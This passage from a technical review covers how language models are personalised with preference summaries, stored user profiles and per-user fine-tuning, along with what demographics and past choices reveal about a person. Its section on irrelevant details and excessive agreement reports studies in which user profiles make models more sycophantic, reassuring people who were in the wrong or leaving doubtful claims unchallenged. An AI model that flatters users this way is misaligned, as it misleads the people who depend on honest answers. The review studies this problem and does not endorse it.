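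A stronger summariser didn't solve the problem. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4o's summaries on two datasets of artificial users who value particular qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. On the dataset with two kinds of user, a reward model trained on these summaries predicted 59.3% of choices correctly. Training a three-billion-parameter summariser jointly with an even smaller reward model raised this to 69.4%, about the same accuracy as giving the reward model the user's true preference. On the dataset with four qualities, the advantage over GPT-4o was only one to two points. Nam and colleagues conclude that automatic summaries, even from GPT-4, often miss the details that matter.

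The gains were smaller with real people. For PRISM participants, PLUS used five conversations to predict choices in a sixth and was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a reward model that had no information about the user. Even so, when Nam and colleagues put the summaries into the prompt, the personalised answers beat the model's default answers in 72% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1.

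Another reward model, rather than the participants, judged those answers. Nam and colleagues had trained it to take account of what participants said in the PRISM survey about the qualities they want from an AI. The comparison covered two prompts for each of 308 people, so the 72% isn't due to chance in sampling, but it could reflect a general bias in the reward model. In one published example, the summary calls for "detailed, factual answers" with examples. The default and personalised answers about abortion both begin by disclaiming any personal opinion, but the personalised one is much longer. A reward model that generally scores detailed answers higher would favour the longer answer even if the summary described someone else. Giving GPT-4o another person's summary would be a simple way to test this.

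#### RLPF

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write summaries that help predict what a person will do next. The summariser, a small Gemini model, reads the names and ratings of 50 films, books or places from one person's history. A larger Gemini model, whose weights stay fixed, then uses only the summary to pick the person's next film, book or place from four options. The summariser gets a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a smaller reward for keeping the summary short.

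Predictions from RLPF's summaries were on average 13.4% better than those from untrained summaries, and 12.4% better than those from the full history, which was nearly four times as long. Wu and colleagues also trained a summariser on an AI's ratings of how coherent, accurate and complete its summaries were. RLPF beat this version by 22%, more than it beat the untrained one, so training for high ratings seems to have made the summaries less useful.

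The trained summaries also helped with most tasks not used in training, such as naming the person's favourite film genre, but accuracy at predicting age fell from 27.4% to 24.6%. RLPF is better evidence for the principle of scoring summaries by how well they support predictions than for any particular use in a chatbot, because you can't tell from a person's next book how they want a question answered.

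#### POPI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, apply the principle to the model that writes the answers, so there is no separate reward model. Let π(*y* | *x*, *z*) be the probability that this model writes answer *y* after reading the prompt and the summary, and π₀(*y* | *x*) the probability without the summary. The loss for one comparison is

ℓ = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*, *z*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*, *z*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] )

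where β is a constant that sets how strongly the ratios count. A summary scores well if reading it makes the model more likely to write the answer the person preferred, relative to the one the person rejected.

Chen and colleagues show that the average loss equals the model's error in using the summary, plus a constant, minus the mutual information between the summary and the person's choice. Mutual information measures how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the choice, beyond what the prompt already reveals. Mutual information would be zero if every user had the same summary, so a summary like "clear, factual, well-structured", which could describe almost anyone's preferences, adds little information about a particular person's choice.

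The summariser and the answering model were both Llama 3.2 3B, and the answering model stayed fixed in the main comparison. GPT-4o judged which of two answers better suited the description of an artificial user. The figures below are win rates on three datasets against the same model with no user information. Users differ in the level of explanation they need in one dataset, in how they like reviews written in another, and in a complex persona in the third.

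| What the prompt contained | Explanations | Reviews | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw past choices | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summary | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Trained summary | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |

Untrained summaries were no better than using no summary on one dataset and clearly worse on another. Training cut the summaries used for explanations from over 500 tokens to about 50, although the reward did not include length. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained summariser to be brief, the win rate stayed at 47.5%, so the improvement from training came from the summaries' content. For example, a trained summary for a child specified child-centric language and simple definitions, while the untrained summaries were long and had much the same structure for everyone.

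Trained summaries can also go into the prompts of other models without further training. Across eight other models, trained summaries won 70.8% of comparisons on explanations, against 55.8% for untrained ones. But untrained summaries did well with some of the stronger models, and with DeepSeek-R1 they won 74.5%, slightly more than the trained ones. A capable model may be able to find the useful sentence in a long, generic profile.

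The people in these tests are much easier to tell apart than most real users. A child and an expert need very different explanations, and GPT-4o, as judge, had the description that defined each user. PRISM-X has real users, but Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o as the summariser without further training, so its results don't show how well a trained summariser would serve the same people.

### What people find when they check each step

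A summariser may also write false statements. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) paid people to check three steps: extracting facts and preferences from past conversations, choosing those relevant to a new prompt, and writing an answer that uses them.

For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B extracted statements such as "the user is a Java developer" from 47 real users' conversations and from three sets of conversations that models had invented. Three annotators then marked 1,983 of these statements as accepted, rejected or uncertain. They found problems with an additional 22% of the statements from real conversations, compared with those from invented ones. Many researchers test their systems on invented conversations and will therefore underestimate how often a stored profile is wrong.

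Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons for the uncertain verdicts. In 53.9% of cases, the model that wrote the summary had generalised too far, for example by recording that someone who once asked for a translation is learning French. In 20.3%, the visible conversation didn't support the statement. In 16.1%, the summary-writing model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. It credited one person with five years of marketing experience that belonged to the fictional applicant in a cover letter.

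Many of these errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments and used it to send doubtful statements back to the extracting model for revision. In a trial with 250 statements, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

Choosing what is relevant proved harder. Annotators and five models classified 3,969 pairs of a user statement and a new prompt by whether the statement should affect the answer. Each annotator marked the statement as relevant in about 20% of the pairs, and the models did so in 40–60%. More than 60% of the statements that a model selected were ones most annotators would have left out. Before further training, for example, one model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, because the explanation could refer to creative processes.

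The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, and agreement between models and annotators was lower than agreement within either group. Asking a second model to check the first one's selection would therefore offer little protection. The gap may be smaller in everyday use, however, because the prompts came from a general collection, and users' own questions would presumably have more to do with their work and interests.

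In the last step, the models wrote a personalised answer using only statements that most annotators had called relevant, and a generic answer without them. The annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, including ties. Even the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above the neutral point. When acting as judges, several of the open models gave extra credit to answers that mentioned the user explicitly, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", but the annotators gave almost none. PRISM-X's rule against mentioning the user description therefore seems sensible.

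The annotators judged answers that the models had personalised for other people. They could recognise a clumsy reference to someone's hobby, but they might have missed a subtle improvement that the person would have noticed. PRISM-X avoids this problem by asking the users.

### Irrelevant details and excessive agreement

Models tend to use a profile in the prompt even when it isn't relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory software retrieves stored information even when none of it is relevant, and that models then give it more attention per token than the user's question. "Attention" here means the measurable weight a model places on each earlier token. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes answers that models should avoid, such as a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's interest in cosmetic surgery, or an explanation of language models that opens with the user's taste in food.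 Checking the profile for errors wouldn't prevent these answers, because the stored facts may be correct.

A less visible problem is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and summarised each student's conversations in a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts based on Reddit posts. In each case, other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

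Without user information, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. The memory profiles raised this rate by 45 percentage points. They raised it by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change it for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For the three affected models, the full conversations from which the profiles were made had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points.

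*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports the same pattern with three memory systems and five models. Answers were more sycophantic with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and the extraction step accounted for much of the increase. Extraction may have this effect because it keeps the user's opinions but drops the replies that disputed them.

The profile, unlike the raw conversations, came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the information in the profile. If they are right, part of any effect of a preference summary would come from the sentence that introduces it. PRISM-X's templates contain a similar instruction to tailor tone and content.

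Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, obtained a result that is hard to explain in this way. They wrote 3,298 messages in which artificial users make doubtful claims, and measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 7.0. A profile of somebody else made little difference, although it too described a user, so at least for these messages the effect depended on whether the profile fitted the person.

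The two findings may apply to different questions. The question "Was I wrong?" invites reassurance, and an instruction to personalise might be enough to elicit it, even without relevant information about the user. A doubtful claim about a person's own field may need a matching profile to seem credible. For example, a claim that a treatment works sounds more convincing if the profile describes a nurse, and the model may then defer to the user's experience when it should check the facts.

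Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. They also found that the effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. This reduction doesn't help in short chats, where the profile is close to the question.

Summaries of people's ratings, which neither study used, could carry a greater risk because they describe what a person likes to hear. According to GPT-4o, the retired man wants answers without negative language. A model could follow that preference by phrasing criticism politely, or by not mentioning that his savings plan is bad.

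## How much demographics and past feedback reveal about a person's preferences

A summary of someone's feedback, or a description of their age or education, can only help if that information reveals what they will prefer next time. These kinds of information could differ greatly in how much they reveal, as a simple invented example shows.

Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones. People aren't fully consistent, so each user picks the kind they prefer 80% of the time. Even a system that knew every user's preference would predict only 80% of choices correctly.

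Now suppose that age identifies a person's type 60% of the time. A system that relies on age predicts a choice correctly if it has the right type and the person chooses in line with it (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), or if it has the wrong type and the person chooses against their actual type (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). The system is therefore right 56% of the time, six percentage points better than a coin toss.

Past choices predict the next one much better. A system that has seen nine of a person's choices can assume the person is whichever type most of them suggest. It will be wrong about the type only if the person chose against it at least five times, which happens about 2% of the time. It therefore predicts the next choice correctly 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 79%, of the time. With one past choice the accuracy is 68%, and with three it is 74%.

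Knowing a person's age doesn't improve a prediction based on the nine choices. A single choice is stronger evidence than age, so age could only matter if the choices were tied, and an odd number of choices can't tie. Age is useful mainly for new users, who have no record yet.

The example assumes that a person's choices are independent of one another and that each was between a short answer and a detailed one, which makes it clear evidence of the person's type. The most important assumption is that tastes are stable across topics. Someone might want detail about medicine but a single line about football. If a person's type on a new topic matches their type on the old topics only 60% of the time, the nine choices predict the next one with 56% accuracy, no better than age.

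Some evidence suggests that preferences are stable over time. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed the PRISM-X participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text when offered the chance, mostly in small ways. But it is easy to agree with one's own general statement, and this agreement doesn't show that a person makes the same kind of choice on every subject.

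### Opinions in surveys

Surveys offer the most data for testing these ideas, because they record many answers from each person alongside their demographics. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) used Pew Research Center surveys of Americans on 15 topics, such as guns, privacy and race. It took 100 respondents per topic, treated a fifth of each person's answers as past opinions and had a GPT-3 model predict the rest.

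With no information about the person, the model chose the right answer 43% of the time. Adding demographics and ideology raised this to 47%. The model reached 52% with only the eight past opinions most similar to the question, and 54% with all three kinds of information. Ideology includes the person's political party, which a short demographic description usually leaves out, so the four-point gain probably overstates how much demographics alone would help.

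The effect of adding past opinions varied by topic. On guns, demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 40% to 51%, and adding past opinions raised it to 63%. On political views, demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 41% to 51%, and past opinions added only one percentage point. On automation, past opinions slightly reduced accuracy.

A past opinion can mislead the model. In one case, a Black Democrat had said in a survey that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The model correctly predicted that they supported the Black Lives Matter movement when it had only their demographics and ideology, but predicted that they didn't when it also had their answer about LGBT rights.

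The past opinions came from the same survey as the questions the model had to answer. Someone's opinion of gun shows is likely to help predict their opinion of gun safety courses, so this test largely avoids the problem of tastes that change with the topic.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more information about each person. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

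Predicting participants' survey answers from their demographics gave 60.4% accuracy, barely more than the 59.3% from always picking the most common answer. The interview transcript gave 69.4%, and the transcript plus the person's other survey answers gave 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers, so the transcript and other answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency. A short paragraph that participants had written about themselves gave 59.7%, no better than demographics, so what people say about themselves doesn't help much unless it is long enough.

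Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Even so, they estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

The advantage disappeared when participants played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average and those from the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the two-hour interview about a person's life apparently did little to help predict how they would divide money.

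### Why richer profiles sometimes add almost nothing

Work on digital twins, which are simulated users built from detailed records of real people, has produced much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The real people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which covered topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation and measured 164 outcomes.

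| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no user information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. By this measure, predictions based on hundreds of answers were no better than those based on 14 demographic facts. Correlation measures whether people with higher predictions on a question also gave higher answers. The full record clearly improved the correlation, although 0.197 is still weak.

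Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

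Correlation is arguably closer to what personalisation needs, since a chatbot has to treat different users differently. But users also care about the absolute level. If a model correctly infers that one person wants longer answers than another but writes too much for both, neither will be pleased. The twins also stayed close to the model's default behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.175 from those the model gave without user information, and by 0.252 from the real person's.

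Later studies of this kind differ on whether more information about a person improves accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.765 for twins given only demographics and 0.757 for twins given 500 of the person's answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which uses a long-running survey panel, found that accuracy rose with more information. Going from basic demographics to the full profile added 8.6 percentage points on hard questions, where a model with no profile did badly, but only 2.2 points on easy ones. An average over mostly easy questions could therefore hide the gain on hard ones.

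Several things probably explain why Park found a 12-point gain and Peng found 0.2 points. Peng's accuracy score gives partial credit, so even random answers get 0.629 and differences look small. The studies also used different models, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. The most interesting difference is how closely the questions matched the information about each person. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered, while Peng's studies put people in new situations. The economic games in Park's study also put people in new situations, and the interviews didn't help there. Information about a person seems to be most useful for questions close to the ones it came from, as the invented example would suggest.

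### Judgements and choices between answers

Opinions about guns or taxes differ considerably from preferences between chatbot answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used datasets closer to those preferences, including ratings of hate speech and of toxicity in chatbot conversations. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to predict ratings from this profile. Other versions of the second model learned to predict ratings from demographics, from the raw past ratings or without any information about the rater.

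Their measure is the usable information in *u*, the description of the rater:

*I*(*u*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) − *H*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the item, *y* is the person's rating, and *H* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a trained model assigns to the rating the person chose. *I* is about zero if *u* doesn't help predict ratings by people who weren't in the training data.

Raw past ratings generally contained the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics, which added little. But in the Pew opinion data, demographics were more informative than the profiles because they included political affiliation. Combining demographics and profiles usually worked better than using either alone. The study's PRISM results, based on only about 8,000 choices, are too noisy to rank the three sources.

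Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether people fall into a few types, as in the invented example. They sorted raters into clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same profile. For toxicity, two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information in the raters' own examples. People in one had a high tolerance for offensive language, and people in the other reacted strongly to negativity. When the researchers used four clusters, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them, so a person's demographics would be a poor guide to their cluster. For the political opinions, two clusters preserved 51% and corresponded closely to liberals and conservatives, so a demographic description that includes ideology is a good guide to a person's type. For hate speech, a few clusters preserved much less of the information, which suggests that the types were less clear-cut.

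*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on chatbot answers. Its method first has a model guess which of two answers a user preferred and explain why. It discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses, then tests the rest on further choices by the same user. The model writes a persona, a kind of preference summary, from the explanations that help most. The method then selects the most informative of the user's past choices to put in the prompt as examples.

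They tested this on 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. They kept only pairs of answers on which five AI judges often disagreed, which removed many of the pairs in which one answer was plainly better. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B picked the answer the user had preferred.

| Information in the prompt | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
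|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographic description | 53.9% | – |
| Running notes, similar to ChatGPT's memory | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| Persona only | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Past examples only | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Persona and past examples | 57.0% | 62.0% |

Past examples helped on both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Neither the demographic description nor the persona improved on an empty prompt, and adding the persona to the examples didn't help either. The margin of error is a little over one point for PRISM and about four for Chatbot Arena.

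Ryan and colleagues conclude that interactions are more useful than demographics. The results for the 70B model fit that conclusion, but for a three-billion-parameter Llama, the demographic description was the best prompt on PRISM, at 55.0%. A small model may not be able to learn much from a set of examples.

All these figures are far below the 79% in the invented example, partly because the past choices are less informative. The typical PRISM participant supplied 22 usable pairs from only five conversations, and several choices about the same subject may reveal the same preference. On Chatbot Arena, where the choices probably covered more subjects, each additional choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points.

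Knowing what people like in general helped predict their choices more than information about the individual did. A reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no information about the individual, reached 63.5% accuracy on PRISM and 71.5% on Chatbot Arena. Adding personas raised these figures by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

### What a summary loses, and when it helps

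A summary can't contain more information about a person's choices than the full record of those choices, so it can only do better if the model uses the record poorly.

How much is lost depends on what the summary contains. Park and colleagues had a model turn each interview into bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, whereas randomly deleting 80% of the transcript reduced it to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues replaced their records of about 128,000 characters with summaries a tenth as long, which gave personality scores instead of the dozens of answers behind them. The twins did about as well as before.

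Both kinds of summary record what people said about themselves. Writing value profiles and personas is harder because it requires inferring why people made their choices. Sorensen and colleagues found that value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best summariser they tested, kept over 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings. However, they had trained a second model to read the profiles, and chatbots usually get no such training. On toxicity, profiles written by two smaller models brought no significant improvement.

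Ryan and colleagues checked their personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged the persona a strong match for the participant's own statement 56% of the time, and for a randomly chosen participant's statement 46–47% of the time. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from wishes that many people share, such as accuracy and clarity, which would explain why the personas improved prediction so little.

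Summaries of a user's past choices work better than the raw choices when the topic changes. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on artificial users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. The accuracy of a reward model given the raw choices fell from 100% to 72.5%. Accuracy was 93.7% with summaries from PLUS, their method for training a summariser, and 85.8% with summaries from an untrained summariser. The model given the raw choices had probably learned to look for cats and dogs, whereas a summary states the preference in a form that works for any animal.

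The benefit was smaller for real people, whose preferences are harder to state in a sentence. The trained summaries predicted PRISM participants' choices in a new conversation with 62.9% accuracy. The raw history gave 60.1%, hardly better than no user information.

A system can select relevant examples from a user's history instead of summarising it. In Hwang's study, the three past opinions most relevant to the question predicted answers as accurately as up to 16 unselected ones combined with demographics and ideology. Selected examples also keep details that a summary might leave out. However, the system has to find relevant examples for each new question, and users can't check them as easily as a paragraph about what they like.

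Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, studied which parts of an example matter. They used LaMP, the benchmark of people's past writing and ratings. Each record pairs an input, such as a news article, with the user's response, such as the headline they wrote. The researchers combined inputs and responses from different records and people to measure the effect of each part.

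The user's own responses brought most of the benefit. It made little difference whether the inputs came from the same user, or whether each response appeared with its own input. Leaving the inputs out also made room in the prompt for more responses, which raised the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.571 to 0.626 when it chose tags for films. Records from other people that resembled the current task were no substitute, and made results worse on four of the six tasks.

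Product ratings were an exception, because a list of scores such as "4, 2, 5" means nothing without the reviews that explain them. A PRISM participant's ratings are likewise useless without the answers they refer to. For chat preferences, it is therefore probably worth keeping the answers that the person approved, together with the verdict. Nam and colleagues found that, for artificial users, leaving out the rejected answers reduced accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 68.3% on one dataset.

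The order of the records also had a small effect, and results were usually best when the most relevant ones came at the start of the prompt. Wu, Shi and colleagues ran these experiments mainly on a model with 250 million parameters and an input limit of 512 tokens. Current models can take thousands of times more input, so saving space matters less, and the effect of order may not carry over.

### Why better predictions need not mean better answers

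Suppose a company with the two types of user from the invented example wants to personalise a chatbot that gives everyone detailed answers. With nine past choices per person, the company can predict 79% of choices. But half of its users already get the kind of answer they like, so among them the personalised version wins about 50% of comparisons. The other half prefer the personalised version about 79% of the time, so the overall win rate is about 64%.

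Now suppose that personalising also introduces a flaw that anyone would dislike, which leads users to reject a quarter of the personalised answers. The win rate falls to 0.75 × 64%, or 48%, so users prefer the generic chatbot more often, even though the company's predictions are just as accurate. Something similar happened in PRISM-X, where the prompted models lost to the generic one largely because their answers were shorter.

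Some preferences also concern things that a given model rarely does. Knowing that the retired man dislikes slang helps to predict his choices between answers from many different models, but it will barely change the answers of the company's own model if that model seldom uses slang.

Even when a model predicts a person's opinion correctly, the person may not want to hear it repeated. The model could use someone's predicted views on guns to choose which arguments to explain, or it could simply agree with them. Hwang and colleagues warn that a model aligned with a user's opinions could create an echo chamber. They suggest that, alongside the personalised reply, it show how a typical member of the user's political or demographic group would answer, and why. More accurate predictions make it easier to flatter the user, and a survey that scores only the predictions doesn't measure whether the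 model uses them for flattery or for useful answers.

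## How fine-tuning personalises a model, and how prompting compares in other studies

A preference summary describes a person's choices in a paragraph, which the model must interpret each time it answers. Preference fine-tuning instead trains the model directly on those choices.

### Pooled fine-tuning

For pooled fine-tuning, Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut for an older procedure with two steps. In that procedure, developers train a reward model on people's choices, as in PLUS, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model write answers with higher scores. A penalty discourages the chat model from moving far from the original. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, explain, the model that best balances score against penalty satisfies

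π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the new model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the original model. The score is *r*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Read backwards, the equation gives the score that a model's probabilities imply, which is β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model:

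*L* = −E[ log σ( β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] ) ]

The other symbols mean the same as in the PLUS loss, with *y*₁ the preferred answer and *y*₂ the rejected one.

Suppose the retired man asks whether to forgive his brother, and prefers an answer that sets out the considerations to a direct instruction to forgive. Before training, the new model is identical to the original, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer four times as likely as it was and the rejected one a quarter as likely, with β = 0.1, a common setting, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × log 4 − 0.1 × log ¼, or 0.28. This gives a probability of 0.57 and lowers the loss to 0.56. A factor of four is a small change for a whole answer, because spread over the 65 or so tokens in a 50-word answer, it makes each token about 2% more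 likely.

This loss doesn't depend on who made the choice. Li and colleagues prove that when several people judge the same two answers, the implied reward model gives each answer a probability of being preferred equal to its share of the votes. If 70% of people always prefer the longer answer and 30% always prefer the shorter one, the model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being preferred. That figure is off by 30 percentage points for each person in the majority and 70 for each person in the minority.

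PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the pooled model rarely had several votes on the same pair of answers and had to generalise from similar questions. Kirk and colleagues point out that this can produce a little accidental personalisation. For example, if people who ask about religion mostly want neutral answers, the model can learn to be neutral about religion without any information about the person asking.

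### Personalised fine-tuning with soft tokens

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, gives the model an input specific to each person. In the PRISM-X version, this input is ten soft tokens for each participant, which go before the prompt instead of any written user information. Training adjusts the soft tokens and the model's weights together, so the personalised model can also learn everything the pooled model learns.

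Each user's soft tokens are a weighted mix of components that all users share:

*e*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*V*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₁₀*V*₁₀

Here *e*ᵢ is the block of ten soft tokens for user *i*. *V*₁ to *V*₁₀ are the shared components, each also a block of ten vectors, and *w*ᵢ₁ to *w*ᵢ₁₀ are user *i*'s own ten weights. One component might produce shorter answers and another more neutral ones, and the retired man would then have large weights on both. Nobody assigns these meanings, and the learned components may not match any trait we could name.

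Sharing the components reduces how much the model has to learn about each person. A token in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in PRISM-X, is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so ten separate soft tokens would require 40,960 numbers per participant. With shared components, each participant requires only ten. Participants gave an average of 46 ratings each, which is little data for learning ten numbers and far too little for 40,960. The 409,600 numbers in the components can be learned from everyone's feedback.

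The training loss, P-DPO, combines two copies of the DPO loss. Write *m*(*u*) for the quantity inside σ when the model has the soft tokens of user *u*:

*m*(*u*) = β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*, *u*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*, *u*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)]

The loss is then

*L* = −E[ α log σ( *m*(*u*) ) + (1 − α) log σ( *m*(*u*₀) ) ]

where *u* is the person who made the choice and *u*₀ stands for a generic user with soft tokens of their own. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the user-specific term gets relative to the user-agnostic one. Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.5.

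In the example of the question about the brother, β is again 0.1. If the man's own soft tokens make his preferred answer 20 times as likely as under the original model, and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, then *m*(*u*) is 0.1 × log 20 − 0.1 × log (1/20), or 0.60, and the user-specific loss is 0.44. If the generic soft tokens change the probabilities by a factor of only four, as in the pooled example, the generic loss is 0.56. The P-DPO loss for this pair is then 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.50.

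The user-agnostic term trains the model to handle users it has no feedback from. It uses the same choices as the user-specific term but attributes them all to a generic user, so the generic soft tokens come to represent preferences that people tend to share. An unknown user gets these generic tokens, and the model then behaves much like the pooled model. In Li and colleagues' full design, the prompt can also include written information about the user, so a new user who fills in a form gets some personalisation from the text. Their soft tokens stay generic until the model is trained again with their feedback.

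Li and colleagues used an invented preference to check that soft tokens can hold one. They relabelled the choices of ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, a six-billion-parameter model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues consider this result ideal, since the shortest possible summary is an empty one. It is also a warning, because a real person who usually picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

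### An adapter for each user

The other main design gives each person a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The usual technique, LoRA, leaves a model's large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

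Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, call their version OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first train a shared model on a task using other people's data, then freeze it and train an adapter on one person's history. To personalise headline writing for a journalist, they train the adapter to predict the headline the journalist wrote for each past article. Unlike DPO, this training needs no rejected answers, but it teaches the model to imitate what a person wrote, which may differ from what they like to read.

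Adapters take up much less space than separate models, but storing one for each user still adds up. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning...*, calculate that an 11-billion-parameter model takes 45 GB and a small adapter for it 55 MB. A million users would need 55 terabytes for adapters, compared with 45,000 terabytes for separate models. Training the 37,560 adapters in their experiments took over 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

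Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, avoid training a new adapter for each person. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, starts with text that could also go into a prompt, usually a summary of the person's history and a few relevant past items. A fixed encoder converts the text into a vector. A hypernetwork takes this vector and a label for a position in the chat model, and outputs the adapter matrices *A* and *B* for that position. It trains on many users at once, learning to produce adapters that help the chat model predict what each person did next.

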